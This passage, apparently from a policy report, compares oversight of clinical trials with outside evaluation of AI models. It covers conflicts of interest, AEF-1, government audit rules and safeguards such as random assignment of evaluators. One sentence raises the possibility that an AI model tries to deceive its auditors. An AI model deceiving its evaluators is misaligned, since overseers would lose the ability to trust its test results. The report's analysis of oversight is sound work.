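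The committee also lacked some of the protections the FDA now recommends. A Merck statistician worked with it. Its chair disclosed family holdings of about $70,000 in Merck shares, and about two weeks before the trial ended he accepted a two-year consulting contract with the company. Krumholz and colleagues criticised these ties in *What Have We Learnt from Vioxx?* (2007), though several of them had consulted for people suing Merck. The chair accepted the contract after the votes to continue the trial, and nobody has shown that either the shares or the contract influenced those votes. The committee had also pushed Merck to examine the heart results, which it would hardly have done if it had only wanted to please the company.

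The published report then made the difference look smaller than it was. Merck's plan counted heart problems only until February 10, 2000, but stomach problems for about another month. Three more Vioxx patients had heart attacks during that month. The article that appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 left them out, reporting 17 heart attacks on Vioxx instead of 20, compared with four on naproxen. In 2005 the journal's editors published an expression of concern, saying that at least two authors had known about the missing cases months before publication. Merck replied that it had set the cut-off in advance. It did so before seeing the final results but after the committee had raised the alarm, and a cut-off chosen that late protects readers much less than one in the original protocol.

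The FDA had the full count by early 2001, so it was better informed than the journal's readers. Vioxx stayed on sale, with a stronger warning from 2002. In September 2004 the monitoring committee of another trial, which compared Vioxx with a placebo, recommended stopping the trial because the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew Vioxx within weeks. The second committee had a much easier decision because the comparison with a placebo ruled out the explanation that naproxen was protecting people.

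### Sponsors and published results

A monitoring committee protects patients while the trial runs, but the sponsor often designs the trial and helps write it up. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a review for the Cochrane network, which combines medical evidence, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. They drew on 75 earlier papers, each covering many studies.

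Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that a product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported a benefit, about 64 of every 100 company-funded ones would. The conclusions of company-funded studies also matched their own results less often. This mismatch is the closest thing in this research to a softened finding, because the summary sounds better while the data stay the same.

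Lundh and colleagues found that company studies were about as good as others on the usual measures of quality, and better at blinding. The bias may therefore come from earlier choices, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one, or from leaving disappointing studies unpublished. Companies might also be better at picking drugs that work. The review's evidence on safety is much less conclusive. Company studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results on harms, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the true effect could be in either direction.

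Trial registration makes it harder for researchers to make a result look better by changing which outcome they emphasise. They record the trial and its main outcome in a public database before they start, so readers can see any later change. The US database, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005, and a 2007 law made it compulsory for many American trials.

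Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 on (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

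Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome at the end, about half of the trials could have looked successful, close to the old rate. That supports the idea that registration made the difference, but the evidence is a comparison over time, not an experiment. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had also improved by 2000, which made it harder for a new drug to show an extra benefit.

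The government at least partly funded all of these trials, and company co-funding made no clear difference. Companies protecting a product therefore can't alone explain the earlier successes. Researchers who hope their treatment works can pick the best-looking outcome even without pressure from a sponsor, and a public plan makes that harder whatever the motive.

### Where the comparison with AI stops

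A drug company can stay blinded because outside doctors treat the patients and a separate statistician keeps the record of who received which treatment. An AI company builds the model, runs it on its own computers and has usually tested it before any evaluator arrives, so it often knows about an unwelcome result first. It can then steer the evaluator away from the problem or prepare its objections, which a blinded drug company can't do.

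Trials also have an agreed endpoint, the outcome they are designed to measure. Deaths are easy to identify, and for less obvious outcomes a separate panel of doctors can decide which cases count without knowing who took the drug. The comparison group shows how many cases to expect without the drug. An AI evaluator could write a similar rule for Heron's break-ins, with the previous model as the comparison. But nobody can count catastrophes this way, so a committee would have to set its threshold on a substitute measure and hope that it reflects the danger.

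The committee's advice gets much of its force from the regulator. When the monitors objected to AstraZeneca's figure, *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data*, published in Nordic Life Science, noted that the FDA would determine whether to authorise the vaccine. AstraZeneca had to satisfy a regulator that could refuse authorisation and would see the full data. Heron's developer could generally release the model whatever its evaluators thought, so an AI committee that could only advise would be weaker than a medical one with the same charter.

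Drug companies must also report harm. If a committee tells a sponsor that serious and unexpected problems are more common among patients taking the drug, US rules require the sponsor to investigate. If the sponsor finds a reasonable possibility that the drug caused them, it must tell the FDA and every doctor running the trial. The White House demanded incident reports from AI companies without stating any penalties.

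Time is a more practical obstacle. The European guideline says that setting up a committee and preparing its meetings can take up to a few weeks, and that a committee may add little to a very short trial. The AI Security Institute's automated tests take only one or two weeks. For short but risky trials, the FDA suggests building in pauses so that the committee can review one group of patients before the next group gets the drug. An AI company could pause in the same way between stages of training or release, if it were willing to wait for the committee's review.

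## Which safeguards apply to AI evaluators, and which are missing?

Most existing safeguards for AI evaluators deal with conflicts of interest. Evaluators who follow AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, are expected to disclose these conflicts, and a new California law will forbid some of them starting in 2029. Neither stops a company from choosing its own evaluator or switching to a more lenient one next time. Governments have begun to encourage or require outside audits, but nearly all of their rules and proposals let the company choose its auditor.

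### AEF-1 and its gaps

The Forum published AEF-1 on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it. Evaluators fill in a checklist about each evaluation.

An evaluator fails the standard if the company it is evaluating has "organizational or financial control" over it. The team that tested Heron, the invented model, would fail if Heron's developer owned it, but could pass if a rival owned it and the team disclosed the rival's shares. Bak-Coleman thinks this is too weak. He points to the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which treat a tie to the maker of a competing drug as a conflict. An expert with such a tie can discuss a treatment guideline but can't vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. AI evaluators could copy this by letting a colleague with a conflict explain the logs but not help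 decide what to conclude.

AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. This general duty arguably covers the recent jobs and pending offers that AEF-1's employment question omits. But people often don't recognise their own conflicts, so a specific question about job discussions and work in the previous four years would help and be easy to add.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that its 19 pages and 39 references omit the large body of research on conflicts of interest. That research, including the coin-jar experiments, gives reasons not to rely too heavily on disclosure.

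His most important criticism is that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California lawmaker who worked on the state's new laws for AI auditors, has heard the same worry from evaluators. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a republished CalMatters article, she quotes them as saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The quote is second-hand and anonymous, but it fits what METR has written about needing good relationships.

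Disclosure does little about this conflict because almost every evaluator has it. If evaluators had to state on the checklist whether they hoped to test the company's next model, nearly all would say yes, and readers wouldn't know which reports to trust less. Longer agreements might help more. If Heron's developer guaranteed the team access to its next three models, the team couldn't lose access to the other two over a blunt report on the first, although the pressure would return as the agreement neared its end.

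The Forum does not seem to have published a reply to Bak-Coleman's criticisms of the standard.

### What evaluators asked for in September

More than 200 people have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as the heads of several organisations that could be hired as embedded evaluators. They ask for five things:

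- **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on what it finds. The evaluator should have full editorial control.
- **Different viewpoints.** Each company should let in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
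- **Openness.** Evaluators should be able to speak to the company's board without going through managers. Companies should have only a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection from lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
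- **Access.** Evaluators should see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and be able to talk to staff one-on-one.

The ban on other business would exclude Accenture, a major Anthropic customer. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the day the letter came out. The signatories don't object to companies paying evaluators, so an evaluator could meet all five conditions and still depend on its client for income.

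Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the access evaluators want. OpenAI's pilots are narrower, as Apollo has complained. Having several evaluators per company would also make it harder to hide one unfavorable report, if all of them can publish. But intellectual property is a broad reason for redaction, and Anthropic could probably have used it to justify many of its cuts to METR's October assessment.

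The letter's protection from retaliation comes closest to addressing future access, but like a promise not to retaliate against staff, it would be hard to enforce. Funding from elsewhere would keep the evaluator in business but wouldn't give it access to the next model.

### Who chooses the evaluator?

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord originally had no deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. They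 have set no date for the auditors to finish.

The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Desai's company sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does omit both points. The deadline could make the problem worse because the White House published it less than a month in advance, which gives a company that hasn't yet found an auditor a reason to hire a firm it already knows.

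The June executive order on government testing asks companies for a month of early access to their models. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The government does this testing itself but needs the companies' cooperation.

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code commits signatories to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models too. They can skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 business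 days. The second exemption makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but a company could offer so little time or access that nobody suitable applies.

The Code leaves the choice of evaluator to the company. The AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission's AI Office has also held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that external evaluators should have, and published the results in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

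Illinois and members of Congress have proposed regular compulsory audits. A July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026), describes both plans. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and Governor JB Pritzker signalled that he would sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would require large developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year and give it unredacted records. A federal centre would set rules on conflicts of interest, receive the results and discipline verifiers who broke the rules.

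| Rule or proposal | Is an outside evaluation compulsory? | Who chooses and pays the evaluator? | Who gets the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | The company | The company, with oversight by a board committee |
| June 2026 executive order | No | The government uses its own testers | The government |
| EU Code of Practice | Only for companies that sign, with exceptions | The company | The company and the EU's AI Office |
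| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year for developers with revenue above $500 million | The company | The company and state officials, with a summary for the public |
| Federal draft | Yes, twice a year for large developers | The company, from a list of licensed verifiers | The company and a federal centre |
| California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | No | The company, with registered auditors only for some audits from 2029 | The company |

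Licensing would exclude the worst evaluators, but a company could still hire the most lenient licensed one. Licensing would do more good if the licensing body also compared evaluators' findings and investigated any evaluator whose findings were consistently milder than the rest. The federal draft would at least put the reports in one place, so somebody could make that comparison.

### California's rules for auditors

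California has two new laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to be audited. An early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 AI safety law, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the final law does not.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of the more detailed law. From January 2029, only auditors registered with the state may conduct "covered" audits, which check the controls a company needs to comply with California law. The law deals with several of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1:

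- An auditor can't take the work if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
- Nobody can audit a system or control that they designed or ran.
- People working on an audit can't look for a job with the company, discuss one or accept one until the audit is over.
- An auditor can't assign someone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had a significant role in what the audit covers.

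If this law had applied to METR's October assessment, the evaluator in job talks with Anthropic would have had to end the talks or leave the project, but could have resumed them the day after the work finished. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but lawmakers removed that rule. The 12-month rule would have done more to prevent auditors from softening their findings than the ban on talks during the audit, because an auditor can hope for a job without telling anyone.

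Licensed accountants are exempt from the law's independence rules if they comply with their profession's own standards. Those standards are often stricter about shares and family ties, so the exemption may not weaken the protection much. But accountants wrote them mainly for financial audits and similar work, where access dependence is a much smaller problem because the client doesn't usually control whether the auditor can examine its competitors' products.

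The law's scope is probably a bigger weakness. An audit of whether Heron's developer followed its published safety plan could be covered, because SB 53 requires developers to follow such plans. A test of whether Heron can break into a hospital's network might not be, unless state law required the developer to run it. Much of what METR and Apollo do could therefore fall outside the rules.

Auditors must give their report to the company, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The report must describe anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, along with any important gaps in access or evidence. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. If somebody complains, the state can investigate, obtain the information it needs and remove the auditor from the registry. The state could use the supporting documents to catch a softened finding years later, but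 somebody first has to suspect one. The public can't do that without the report, so complaints would probably have to come from people at the auditor or the company.

The other law, SB 813, requires the state to set up a way by 2028 to designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the system as voluntary and says these organisations must remain independent of the companies they assess.

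Under an early draft of SB 813, if a certified model injured someone, a court would also have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. That would have made a lenient certificate valuable, much like an investment-grade credit rating. Lawmakers dropped the idea, so California's designated organisations will face less pressure to certify leniently.

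Governor Gavin Newsom has also asked a group of experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate audit. The group was due to report in November.

### Safeguards from other fields

Credit rating, clinical trials and auditing have developed protections that go well beyond disclosure. AI evaluators have some of them in a weak form.

| Safeguard | Where it comes from | Status in AI evaluation | Main obstacle |
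|---|---|---|---|
| Random or central assignment | Gujarat's pollution audits, and the rating board that Congress considered | Companies choose, except when governments do the testing | Companies can refuse access to an evaluator they don't want |
| Pooled payment | Gujarat | Anthropic and others have proposed it, and donors fund METR | No law makes companies pay into a pool |
| Rotation | Financial auditing, and EU rules for some credit ratings | No general rule | New evaluators need time to learn a company's systems |
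| Cooling-off periods | Financial auditing | OpenAI's pilots include them, and California will require one before some audits but not after | The companies that evaluators assess are also their likeliest employers |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | Clinical trials | Companies set their own warning levels, and evaluators can still judge how to apply them | Tests go out of date, and nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe directly |
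| Direct reporting to a regulator | Clinical trials, where the FDA can ask for the monitors' records | The EU has a partial version, and Illinois and the federal draft include one | US regulators have no general power to stop a release |
| Back-checks | Gujarat | Evaluators rarely repeat each other's tests on private models | A second team needs the same access, and many findings are judgments |
| No other business with the client | Financial auditing | The September letter demands it, and California's law could forbid some of it | Large consultancies also use and sell AI |

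Assignment and pooled payment need to go together, as the Gujarat researchers argued. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments pay evaluators or arrange pooled funding, but each developer would still hire its own evaluator. Anthropic also wanted evaluators to publish a review of each company's latest risk report, including whether its redactions were appropriate.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects to companies selecting the vendors that assess them. It proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators and protect their independence. Such a body could also assign evaluators to companies, but only if companies had to accept its choice.

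The inspection system at American nuclear plants already combines several of these protections. Bak-Coleman notes that the idea of embedded AI evaluators borrows from the resident inspectors who work at those plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs the inspectors, decides where they work and limits how long they stay at one site. Plant operators pay fees to the commission, not to the inspectors, and can't replace an inspector they find too strict. Embedded AI evaluators also work inside the company they assess, but so far no such regulator backs them.

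Evaluators can fix thresholds in advance without a new law. Before testing begins, an evaluator could publish its threshold, the time allowed for each attempt and the earlier model it would use for comparison. It could still change these if something unexpected happened, but it would have to explain why.

### Are there enough evaluators?

Compulsory audits could create more work than qualified evaluators can do. The Forum has only twelve members, and not all of them test for the same dangers. In 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" when they opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. They had a point about the lack of professional standards, but their argument is partly circular, because few firms will train AI auditors while hardly anyone has to hire them.

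Random assignment would reduce the advantage of being lenient even in a small field. Suppose four teams are qualified to test Heron and one is much more lenient than the others. A developer that can choose its evaluator can hire that team every time, while a random draw would pick it only a quarter of the time. Even with only two teams, leniency would not win extra work, since each team would get about half the jobs whatever it reported.

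The larger difficulty is that the teams aren't interchangeable. An expert in computer security may know little about biological weapons, and an evaluator who spent six months learning Anthropic's systems would have to start again at Google. A central body could preserve some of this knowledge by assigning teams within each specialty to a company for two or three years, although a longer stay gives people more time to make friends and grow used to the company's way of thinking.

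### Security and cost

A company has reason to worry that evaluators it didn't choose will leak information. A central body could reduce this risk by vetting evaluators before they joined the pool, and the company could object to an individual for a specific reason. The body would need to judge those objections itself, because a company that could reject anyone on security grounds without giving evidence would soon be choosing its evaluator again.

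The cost looks manageable for the largest developers. METR's October assessment took about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. If a year of an evaluator's time cost $600,000 including overheads, the labor would cost about $320,000. Computing might add $400,000, roughly the value of the free model use in the Hugging Face investigation, for a total of $720,000. That would be about 0.14% of annual revenue for a developer just above the Illinois threshold of $500 million. The estimate leaves out the time of the company's own staff, and continuous embedded work would cost far more. Smaller developers might struggle to afford even the basic version, as Desai warns, which is a good reason for a revenue threshold.

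A registry would also cost governments money. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported that the state expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of the registry. That is close to the annual budget of the federal centre that tests AI models. The registry would not test any models, so a state with limited money might do better to hire its own evaluators.

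### Audits that become a formality

A compulsory audit can produce reassuring paperwork without making anyone safer. In Gujarat, the law required plants to buy audits but did not ensure that the audits were honest.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Companies have some reason to prefer reassuring audits. Their association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), recommends outside assessments "where appropriate" and says they may help confirm safety claims or build confidence in them. An assessment can honestly confirm a claim, but an evaluator whose job is to confirm it may look less hard for evidence against it.

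Compliance checks are particularly easy to turn into a formality. Suppose Heron's developer has a safety plan that requires two-hour hacking trials. An auditor could truthfully confirm that the company ran the trials, recorded the results and followed its plan, without anyone finding out what Heron could do in two days. The federal draft is meant to avoid this by requiring verifiers to assess whether the plan is adequate. This is much harder to judge, and it gives an evaluator who wants to keep a client more room to choose a mild answer.

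Audits also vary widely in depth. One auditor might spend a week reading documents the company selected, while another might monitor its systems all year and plan for the possibility that the company or the model is trying to deceive them. A law that only requires "an independent audit" allows both, and the shallower audit is cheaper and less likely to find a problem. Minimum standards for access and time would matter at least as much as the requirement to hire an auditor.

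In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Amodei argued that governments should require outside testing of advanced models and block or reverse the release of those that fail. This would make it much harder for a company to ignore an unwelcome finding. But if companies still chose and paid their evaluators, the pressure to soften findings would probably be stronger than it is now, because a model's release could depend on the results.
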